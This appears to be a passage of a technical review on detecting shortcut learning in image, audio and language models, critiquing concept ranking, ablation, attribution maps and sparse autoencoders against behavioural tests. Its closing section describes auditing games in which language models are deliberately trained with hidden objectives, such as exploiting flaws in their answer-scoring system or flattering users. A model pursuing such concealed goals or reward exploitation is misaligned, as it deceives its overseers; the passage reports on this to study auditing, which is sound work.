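Visual Concept Ranking, introduced in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026), takes the procedure further. It is designed for models that take images and text together and answer in words. It tests thousands of words, so the auditor does not need to suspect any of them beforehand. Janizek also worked on the COVID-19 study that uncovered the laterality markers.

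The auditor supplies a few hundred images and a list of concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus some dermatology terms. CLIP then scores how well each word matches each image. These scores replace human labels, which would be impractical to collect for so many words.

The next step finds a concept direction for each word. For every image, the software records the activations in one layer of the audited model at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. It then fits a linear formula that predicts CLIP's scores for the word from these activations. If aᵢ is the list of activations for image i and yᵢ is CLIP's score, the software chooses the weights w that minimise

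Σ(aᵢ · w − yᵢ)² + λ|w|²

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, many formulas would fit perfectly, because each image has thousands of activations and there are only hundreds of images. Scaling w to length 1 gives the concept direction v.

The software then measures how sensitive the answer is to movement in that direction. For a skin lesion, the quantity of interest, S, is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "malignant". The gradient gᵢ shows how S changes when each activation for image i changes slightly. The concept's score is the average over all N images:

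sensitivity = (1/N) Σ gᵢ · v

Suppose there were only two activations, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity would be 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. Moving the activations by 0.1 in the concept direction would raise S by about 0.022, and so raise the probability of "malignant" by about 2%.

The software repeats the calculation on resampled versions of the image set to see which scores are stable. It then uses a t-test to check whether each concept's average score differs from zero, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts.

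This test is less strict than it looks, because the auditor chooses the number of repeats. For example, a concept with an average score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across 25 repeats has a t of 0.02/(0.02/√25) = 5, which narrowly fails the corrected threshold for 10,000 concepts. With 100 repeats and the same average and standard deviation, t is 10 and the concept passes easily, although the auditor has added no images. A significant result therefore shows that the average score in this image set differs from zero, but not that the concept has a large effect or that another set of images would give the same result.

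### What the 92% measures

Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on data for which they knew the right answer. They generated simple pictures with eight pairs of features, such as red or green objects and squares or circles, and trained models on data in which the features were linked to the label to different degrees. They then used a set of pictures in which the features were unrelated to measure each feature's real effect, which they defined as the difference in the model's average output between pictures with and without the feature. Across 800 comparisons, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with these effects.

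The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the method failed on the other two, left or right and top or bottom. An auditor who used only this method could overlook a cue like the position of the shoulders in the COVID-19 films, whereas an attribution map can show location directly. For two of the six successful pairs, the researchers had to change the words they tested after seeing the ranking. The expected words for hollow and filled shapes were not significant, so they switched to "loops" and "spots", which were at the top of the ranking. They made a similar change for striped and solid shapes.

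The researchers compared the method with a simpler one that correlates CLIP's scores for a concept with the model's outputs, without using the model's internals. When the test pictures resembled the training pictures, the simpler method did slightly better.

The researchers then designed a harder trial with a misleading cue. In training, one feature appeared in every positive picture and no negative ones, while a second appeared in 10% of positives and 90% of negatives. A model should learn to treat the second feature as evidence against a positive label. In the pictures used for the audit, they reversed this link, so that the second feature appeared in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives.

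| Method | Right direction for the reliable feature | Right direction for the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Concept Ranking | 98% | 92% |
| Correlating CLIP scores with outputs | 100% | 18% |

The trial covered 60 trained models. The simpler method did worse than guessing on the misleading feature because the trial was designed to make it fail. The models gave high scores to positive pictures, and most of those pictures now contained the misleading feature, so the feature appeared to raise the score. Hospital data could mislead an auditor in the same way if a marker accompanied the disease but the model ignored the marker.

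The simpler method never changed a picture, so the 18% is not the result of a counterfactual test. A tester who added the second feature to pictures without it would have measured its effect directly. The researchers used a behavioural measurement to establish the real effects in their first trial. Even without editing pictures, a tester could have removed most of the confusion by comparing only positive pictures with and without the feature. The trial shows that gradients and activations can be better evidence than a raw correlation, but not whether they are better than a well-designed behavioural test.

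The researchers also assumed that a negative score for the second feature was correct in every case. But the first feature predicted the label perfectly, so the second may have been of little use to some models.

### From "tattoo" to surgical ink

Visual Concept Ranking's best medical result came from investigating an odd pattern in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an openly available model. When Janizek and colleagues added example cases to the prompt, the model got better at recognising malignant lesions on dark skin and worse on light skin. They ran the method separately for each skin type, with and without the examples.

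One or both of the concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) raised the predicted chance of malignancy in three of the four settings, the exception being light skin with examples in the prompt. These labels were misleading, because the images that scored highest on them showed blue or purple ink, and only a person looking at the images could have corrected them. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with such ink before taking a biopsy, so the ink is a sign that a doctor was already suspicious.

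The researchers then predicted that ink would raise the model's estimate in those three settings but not in the fourth. They generated pictures of plain skin, added four purple dots to each and compared the model's outputs before and after. The results matched the prediction, which is strong support because an effect of the editing alone would be unlikely to disappear only in the setting predicted from the ranking. A control with skin-coloured dots would have shown whether the colour mattered. The experiment also did not test whether losing this shortcut caused the model's poorer results on light skin, though this is plausible.

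In a larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, words such as "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the predicted chance of malignancy. The matching images showed faces and scalps. The model also gave lower estimates for generated pictures of faces and scalps than for plain skin. Body site can be a legitimate clue, but skin cancer is common on the face and scalp, so this bias could lead to missed cases.

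On chest X-rays, one of the top concepts for an abnormal film was "wiring", which corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, but they did not add or remove any wires, so wiring, unlike the ink, is still a candidate shortcut. The method also needs access to gradients, which rules out commercial models that can only be used over the internet.

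### An attention head that looks at the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) reach a much stronger conclusion about inspection in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, a study of chest X-rays. They examined a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and combines them using units called attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and collects information from the patches in proportion to their weights.

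The network had 144 heads and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers ran 200 chest X-rays through it and looked for heads with unusually concentrated attention. One head, labelled L8H10, put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of the first X-ray they examined, which contained text in the top left corner. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%.

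The researchers counted an X-ray as affected if the head's attention per patch was at least twice as high in the top left corner as in the centre of the image. This was true of 123 X-rays, or 62%, and of 79% of a second set of 200. They also found similar heads in two other vision transformers.

The average effect was smaller than in the first film. In affected films, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention on average, or 1.64% each. An even spread over the image would have given them about 5% in total.

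To test whether the text drew the head's attention, Muhumuza and Kalenzi used software to paint over the corner with the surrounding texture. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 films. In those films, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52, while in the others it hardly changed. Something in the corner therefore did draw the head's attention, but it may have been contrast more than text. The affected films had more contrast in that corner, and the researchers did not report how many films had text there. They also did not replace one hospital's code with another's, which would have shown whether the head responded differently to different codes.

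Next, they ablated the head in two classifiers that other developers had trained on chest X-rays. In the first, the predicted diagnosis changed in 4.9% of affected films and 5.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.340). In the second, it changed in only one film. When they ablated two more heads along with L8H10 in the first classifier, the figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%, again with no clear difference (p = 0.532).

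Muhumuza and Kalenzi write that "mechanistic auditing finds what behavioural testing cannot." They conclude that the network stores the text in so many places that removing a few heads makes no difference, and that the danger will appear only when the classifier moves to a hospital with different annotations.

### The behavioural test that is missing

The study does not support this conclusion, because it contains no behavioural test for reliance on the text. Ablation alters the model's internals, so a null result from ablation means that one inspection method failed to confirm what another found. The researchers had working classifiers and films with the corner painted over, but they report only how painting over the corner changed the head's attention, not whether it changed any diagnosis. They also did not measure a classifier's accuracy at a second hospital, and they used their second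 set of X-rays only to measure attention again.

Redundancy among heads would not stop a counterfactual test from detecting reliance on the text. If ten heads carry the same information, ablating three leaves seven, whereas removing the text from the film takes the information away from all ten. A tester can also imitate the feared change of hospital by pasting another hospital's text onto the films. Behavioural tests could still miss a response to some unusual text that nobody tried, but the study gives no evidence of such a response.

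The comparison between affected and unaffected films was also too small to establish that the head has no effect. Ablation changed the classification of about 6 of 123 affected films and 4 of 77 unaffected ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −7 to +6 percentage points, so a noticeably larger effect on the affected films could have gone undetected. The researchers also identified the affected films with the original network, and did not report whether L8H10 still attended to the corner in the two classifiers they ablated.

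The researchers checked this in a network they trained themselves. After training on 200 X-rays, 121 of the 123 affected films were still affected, which shows the behaviour can survive further training. They suggest that training may strengthen it, but this is based on a rise in the share of affected films from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two films.

### A hidden risk or a harmless habit

Two explanations fit the results. The classifier may use the text through several components, so ablating a few of them has little effect. Or the head's attention to the corner may not affect the diagnosis.

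The first explanation is plausible because later components can make up for ablated ones, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports for language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler account, based on its finding that many later components already counteract an important one during normal operation, in proportion to the strength of its signal. Suppose a component raises the score for an answer by 2.0 and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.8. Ablating the first removes both effects, so the score falls by only 1.2 and the component looks less important than it is. Of the 81 directions tested in four language models, 52 behaved like this. The opposition reduced the measured effect but did not hide it. Reversing the signal in just one or two neurons still cut the models' preference for the right answer by more than half.

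OSCAR reports a closer parallel in image models. Removing the direction that a probe used to read sex or gender hardly changed the predictions of models that relied heavily on that shortcut. A model can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut even when ablation has little effect. But removing the direction from the balanced models had just as little effect, so the result could not distinguish a faulty model from a sound one.

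The second explanation also has support. L8H10's attention pattern developed in a network trained on photographs, with no diagnoses to predict, so it cannot have begun as a shortcut for disease. Vision transformers often attend strongly to patches that contain nothing useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes heavy attention to uniform backgrounds, and *DEX-AR* (2026) mentions corners and plain walls as places where these networks store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring half of the patches barely affected a network's accuracy on ImageNet. These findings do not fully explain L8H10, which seems to respond to contrast and whose attention to the corner fell when the corner was painted over. But they show that strong attention to a patch is poor evidence that the output depends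 on it.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that ablating three heads rules out the harmless explanation, because more diagnoses changed but the changes were no more common in films with text. The same result would be expected if the head were harmless, since removing three working parts of a network will disturb some predictions, and there is no reason for the disturbance to be greater in films with text. They also chose the two extra heads for their concentrated attention, and do not report that either of them attended to the corner.

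Attention heads that process text can measurably affect a model's accuracy when its images contain text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on photographs with the wrong label written on them. They ranked the attention heads by how much they attended to the text, then ablated them one at a time, keeping only the ablations that improved accuracy on the altered photographs. This raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points and lowered it by less than 1 point on ordinary photographs. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and ablating the heads recovered up to 19.3%.

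In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that attention weights alone do not show what a head takes from the patches it attends to. They selected heads by analysing their outputs instead, then confirmed the selection by turning those heads' attention away from the image patches, which improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 46.9%. These results do not carry over directly to L8H10, because CLIP learns from captions, and reading text in images helps it match them. But they do show that ablating text-reading heads in a vision transformer can have a measurable effect despite redundancy between heads, and that the effect is easiest to see when the text points to a wrong answer.

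### What an ablation can prove

In the position paper *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers who make causal claims about a model's internals should state the assumptions behind them and test at least one. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count does not show how common the omission is, but their analysis of what each method assumes is useful here.

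If ablating a component changes the output more than a suitable control does, the component affects the output for the inputs tested. It may still not do the job the auditor has in mind, and other components may do that job too. The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the component's activity. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting the activity to zero removes a different amount of signal than setting it to an average value, and that the amount removed varies from one input to the next.

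A null result proves less, because an auditor who concludes from it that the model does not use a cue must assume that the cue's information was only in the ablated part, that the ablation removed all of it, and that the chosen measure would have detected the change. Lin and Liu point out that a null effect can reflect information spread over many components. Muhumuza and Kalenzi treat this possibility as a finding, but their result is as compatible with a classifier that ignores the text as it is with information spread over many heads.

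### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could decide between the explanations by combining the edit with the ablation. They would first check that the classifier still contains the head. They would then run it on films with corner text, testing each film with the text in place, with the text removed, with another hospital's text pasted in, and with a control patch painted over elsewhere. They would repeat these runs with the head ablated and record both the change in log odds and the flip rate.

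| Comparison | If the classifier uses the text through several components | If the head is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Text removed, head intact | Predictions change more than with the control patch | No more change than with the control patch |
| Text removed, head ablated | Predictions still change | No more change than with the control patch |
| Another hospital's text pasted in | Predictions may shift towards what that text accompanied in training | No consistent shift |

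A third possible outcome is that removing the text changes the predictions when the head is intact but not when it is ablated. This would mean that the text affects the diagnosis mainly through the head.

The experiment should include one classifier trained on films where the text accompanies the disease and another trained on films where it does not. The first would show that the test can detect reliance when it exists, which matters if the second shows none. Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose a similar comparison as the most important next step, with training on films with consistent annotations and on films with the annotations removed. Their concern would have a firmer basis if the head were harmless in ordinary classifiers but classifiers used it for diagnosis whenever their training data linked text with disease. Developers who start from a network containing such a head would then have reason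 to remove corner text before training, even though that network had never used the text to diagnose anyone.

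## How often inspection misses shortcuts or raises false alarms

Auditors usually cannot tell how many shortcuts an inspection has missed, because nobody has a complete list of the cues a real model uses. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether each inspection tool finds it. They also run the tool on a model trained without the planted shortcut to check for false alarms.

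### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave one class a cue, either a hospital's tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

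The researchers checked the results of inspection against a counterfactual test of behaviour, which they treated as the truth about whether a network relied on a cue. They counted a network as faulty if its flip rate was above 85%, and as clean if its flip rate was below 10% for every cue and class.

They computed attribution maps in four ways and compared pairs of maps using a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They made three main comparisons:

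- **Known shortcut:** the faulty network's map of an image with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- **Unknown shortcut:** the faulty network's map of an image without the cue, against the clean network's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the auditor would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** the clean network's map of an image with the cue, against the faulty network's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the clean network would look faulty too.

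The table gives the scores for hand X-rays. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Cue and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
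| Blur, known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown shortcut | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the image contained it, and the results for stripes were similar, but none highlighted the blur. With the plain gradient, the faulty network's map of a blurred image was more similar to the clean network's map (0.48) than to the ideal one (0.21).

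False alarms are just as serious. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the clean network's maps with the ideal map, and the most striking result came from the dog pictures. With the plain gradient, the clean network's map scored 0.76 and the faulty network's scored 0.71, so an auditor who saw both would have had slightly more reason to suspect the clean network.

The scores for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. A score of 0.37 means, on the researchers' own scale, that the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, so the faulty network's maps looked different. But an auditor seldom has a clean version of the same network to compare against. The measures also don't compare two clean networks, whose maps might differ just as much through chance in training. The scores therefore cannot show whether an auditor would notice a problem.

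*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a more encouraging result from a simpler experiment. A network learned to associate a white square in the corner of a picture with cars. Its accuracy was 98.0% with the square present and 63.0% without it. When the square was present, the brightest point of a gradient map fell in that corner 96% of the time. With Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from a late layer of the network, the brightest point always fell there. Even without the square, the maps peaked in that corner 56% of the time with gradients and 92% with Grad-CAM, while a clean network's maps rarely did. An auditor who kept seeing a bright spot in an empty corner would have good reason to investigate. Inspecting these maps probably works best for a cue with a fixed position, because the network can stay sensitive to that position even when the cue is absent.

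### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept directions. For the hand X-rays, their concepts were parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, plus the planted cues. When they tested for the planted cues specifically, the method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than attribution maps did. But when they tested only the anatomical concepts, the scores of faulty and clean networks were too similar to tell apart.

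The third tool ranked training images by influence, which is how much the network's error on a test image would change if a training image had more weight. When the researchers chose a test image with the cue, the top-ranked training images for a faulty network tended to contain the cue too. This worked for all three cues, including the blur, but the auditor had to know to choose a test image with the cue. The faulty networks' top-ranked images also belonged to the correct class more often, which many people would take as a sign of a good model.

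Software can cut images into segments and test each segment as a concept, so that auditors don't have to name concepts in advance. Adebayo and colleagues found that the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur. They therefore advise auditors to use all these tools to check a suspected, visible cue. But an auditor who already suspects a cue could also add it to some images and measure the flip rate directly, as the researchers did.

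### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants to test what people would conclude from an explanation, which similarity scores do not measure. Each participant saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether to recommend the classifier for deployment. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

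| Explanation | Clean model, no hint | Clean model, hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept directions | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty models. With a hint, only concept directions did, and only for visible cues.

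The explanations had some effect even without a hint. Attribution maps and concept directions lowered the median rating of faulty models from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, and left the rating of clean models at 4. Participants apparently became less confident in the faulty models, but not enough to reject them. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both clean and faulty models, so they seem only to have made people more cautious.

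Professional auditors might do better than the study's participants, since only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The study does not compare inspection with behavioural testing, because no group saw a flip rate or the model's accuracy on images without the cue.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied five examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on seven new images. Those who received uninformative explanations of the classifier's decisions predicted less accurately than those who received none.

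### Information that people overlook

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations often contain evidence of a shortcut in a form people do not notice. They replaced the human reader with a second network, which classified explanations one at a time as coming from a faulty or a clean model.

For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise spread over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the reader on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30. Each cell in the table gives the reader's accuracy for flat shapes, then for three-dimensional ones, where guessing would give 0.50 for either.

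| Cue | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

For three-dimensional shapes, the reader was at least 98% accurate even on attribution maps of images that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the class linked with it. A person would see nothing wrong in these cases.

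The experiment shows that the maps contain the information, but it does not give auditors a way to find an unknown shortcut. Nobody described the planted cue to the reader in words, but the reader had learned from dozens of models with exactly the same cue. A hospital with one finished model has no such collection. A better test would train the reader on models that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on models that rely on noise. The reader may also have recognised some other effect of training on altered images, in which case its accuracy would overstate how clearly the maps reveal the shortcut itself.

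Cardozo and colleagues also tested the three similarity measures from the 2022 trial on artificial maps of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996, while ideal maps scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990. Because the measures barely separated noise from ideal maps, they are a poor basis for choosing between tools. Adebayo and colleagues had reported scores near zero for pairs of random images, so the result probably depends on how researchers scale the maps. The 2022 scores are therefore more useful for comparing conditions within that trial than as absolute grades.

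### Automated readers

Since then, several groups have used language models to describe what many explanations have in common. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) applies this idea to sound. The software uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it is a form of behavioural testing, but it addresses the same problem of finding a cue that nobody has named.

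The software silences short segments of a recording and measures how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most influential tenth of the recording and passes it to six audio-language models, which describe it. For each class, another language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips and proposes up to five recurring concepts. A concept is kept only if at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

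The researchers trained five classifiers on data in which one class of sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. They judged that a classifier had learned the shortcut if its recall, averaged over the target class and all the others, fell significantly when the accompanying sound was absent.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Related concept reported |
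|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The software named three of the four learned shortcuts and described the fourth only vaguely. One of the six audio models recognised the wind, but the voting rule discarded its answer because the others did not. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but also discards some real findings.

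Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their evidence is limited. The clips used to explain the faulty applause classifier contained laughter, so a tool that picked segments at random might also have reported "laughter". The clean classifiers were apparently explained using clips without the accompanying sound, so the tool could not have reported it wrongly. The dog classifier is the only real control, because its clips contained clocks that the classifier did not use. Using clips with laughter to explain a clean applause classifier would be a stronger check.

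The scoring also left out unexpected concepts. The list for the clean applause classifier included "beep" and "explosion". The researchers think the audio models misidentified cut-off music as a beep and dense clapping as an explosion. An auditor who did not know the right answer would have had to investigate both.

Similar tools exist for images. *ViG-Bias* (2024) feeds attribution maps into software that searches for groups of images on which a model fails. It first checked the maps on a hair-colour classifier and found that they overlapped more with the face, the misleading region, on images that broke the pattern in the training data. *DEXTER* (2025) describes in words what a classifier responds to. For the class "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. This is good reason to suspect a shortcut, but snow and dogs are reasonable evidence for a sled, so an auditor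 would still have to test pictures without a sled.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) uses software to look for concepts that a classifier wrongly associates with a class, then generates pictures containing those concepts to test whether they mislead the classifier. In one case, the classifier labelled pictures of peafowl as fire trucks, although the bird filled much of the picture and there was no truck. It made no errors on pictures without the suspected concept, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain the mistakes. Automated inspection is most useful when followed by a check like this, which can rule out false alarms.

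### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders could reveal cues inside a model without anyone naming them first. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features help in practice. They trained probes on two language models for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some probes used autoencoder features and others used the models' ordinary activations.

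For each task, the researchers chose the best probe on one set of examples and measured its AUC on another. They chose first from ordinary probes alone, then from ordinary and autoencoder probes together. Adding the autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average AUC when data were plentiful, and gave no average benefit when data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with changed test data, such as text in another language, ordinary probes generally did better.

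The features did reveal a shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while human texts more often ended in a space. An ordinary probe led to the same conclusion, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million words and word fragments from other texts.

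Another feature flagged ungrammatical sentences that a grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. An ordinary probe flagged many of the same sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that simpler methods could match the autoencoders at finding such problems. However, they made both discoveries with the autoencoder and tried the ordinary probe afterwards, when they knew what to look for. It is unclear whether they would have noticed the full stops using the ordinary probe alone. The full stops were a shortcut in the dataset that a probe could learn, and they did not test whether the language model relied on them.

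Automatic descriptions of features can also mislead. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another seemed to detect mentions of a living room, but it did not respond to the French translation.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), raises a more basic doubt about whether the usual tests show that an autoencoder has found real features. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. The researchers replaced one of these parts with random values and trained the rest. They also tried a version whose directions could move only a limited distance from random starting points. If the tests do detect real features, these versions should score much worse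 than a fully trained autoencoder. The table shows results for one layer of a language model.

| Version | Variation in activations reproduced | Accuracy of best single feature as a probe | Score for targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

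One test measured how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its description. The fully trained version scored 0.90, and the best of the other versions scored about 0.87. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model uses. With more than 70,000 features, some will also match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random versions match the trained one is too strong. Full training did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The most successful alternative was also far from random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. It could still learn a good deal within that limit, because such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any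 chosen direction at right angles to its start, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this model.

The researchers' experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence that inspection misses features, because they knew the correct ones. They mixed 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the result. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones. If real models behave similarly, an auditor could easily miss a shortcut that occurs in few images, such as a mark left by an unusual scanner.

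### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that inspection tools can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. It cites studies in which attribution maps still looked sensible after researchers randomised a network's weights, and in which sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in untrained language models. The paper compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that appeared to track human emotions, after running thousands of statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

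The remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough for significance at the 5% level only if none matches the network.

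In one experiment, researchers trained probes on BERT's activations to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The words in a review carry information about its opinion, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the trained network's middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies.

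This control, which compares probes on trained and random networks, tests whether training added information, not whether a model relies on a cue. A hospital's tag is visible in the image, so a probe may be able to read it from a random network too. The probe could then read the tag no better from the trained network, even if that network used the tag for every diagnosis. An auditor who applied this control to avoid false alarms could therefore dismiss the tag and miss the shortcut.

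A clean network trained for the same task is a more relevant control for shortcuts, because it shows what the tool outputs when a model has learned the task without the cue. It also takes more work, because someone must obtain balanced data and train the network. Several other controls don't require retraining the network. Auditors can re-randomise a single block of it, or shuffle the labels before training a probe to see how well the probe does when there is nothing to find. They can also repeat the analysis on resampled images to see how much the result varies.

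Ablation, or switching a component off, can miss a component that matters if another one duplicates it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components each copy the same signal, and the output is "yes" if either is on. Switching off one component changes nothing, so ablation suggests that it doesn't matter. But switching it on when the signal is absent changes the output from "no" to "yes". An auditor can therefore find some redundant components by activating them as well as ablating them.

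### Detection by tool and type of shortcut

The table combines these trials with the cases described earlier. A visible cue is one a person could point to, while a diffuse cue, such as blur or noise, is spread over much of the input. A dash marks a combination that none of these trials tested.

| Tool | Known, visible | Known, diffuse | Unknown, visible | Unknown, diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Found tags and stripes, with false alarms (Adebayo and colleagues) | Missed blur; comparing maps across models gave evidence of reliance on sex, unconfirmed for X-rays | Led researchers to markers and shoulder position in COVID-19 films; did not lead study participants to reject faulty models | Missed blur |
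| Concept directions | Found tags and stripes | Missed blur | Missed tags and stripes absent from the concept list; Visual Concept Ranking led to surgical ink | Missed blur |
| Influential training images | Found tags and stripes if the test image contained them | Found blur if the test image contained it | Missed tags and stripes | Missed blur |
| Network trained to read explanations | Found squares and stripes (Cardozo and colleagues) | Found noise | – | – |
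| Probes | Showed that models encode a cue, not that they use it | Same | Found full stops, after an autoencoder had revealed them (Kantamneni and colleagues) | – |
| Sparse autoencoders | – | – | Found full stops in a dataset | – |
| Ablation | Found components that respond to misleading text on photographs | – | Found no effect from a component that attends to the corners of X-rays | – |
| Automated descriptions of sound (behavioural) | – | – | Found laughter and speech (Bolaños and colleagues) | Reported wind as "continuous sound" |

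## Trials of inspection against behavioural testing in language models

The trials on classifiers tested whether inspection tools reveal a planted shortcut, but none compared auditors who had an inspection tool with auditors who had a good behavioural test. Researchers have made that comparison on language models.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to behave in some unusual way, and auditors try to identify the behaviour without being told what it is. Researchers can give auditors different tools and compare their success rates to measure each tool's uplift, which is how much it improves an auditor's performance. The format goes back to 2025, when Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams of people to audit a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,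 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

Auditing games with people are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer cannot play again. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released a set of 56 models for an AI agent to audit instead. They made each one by giving Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

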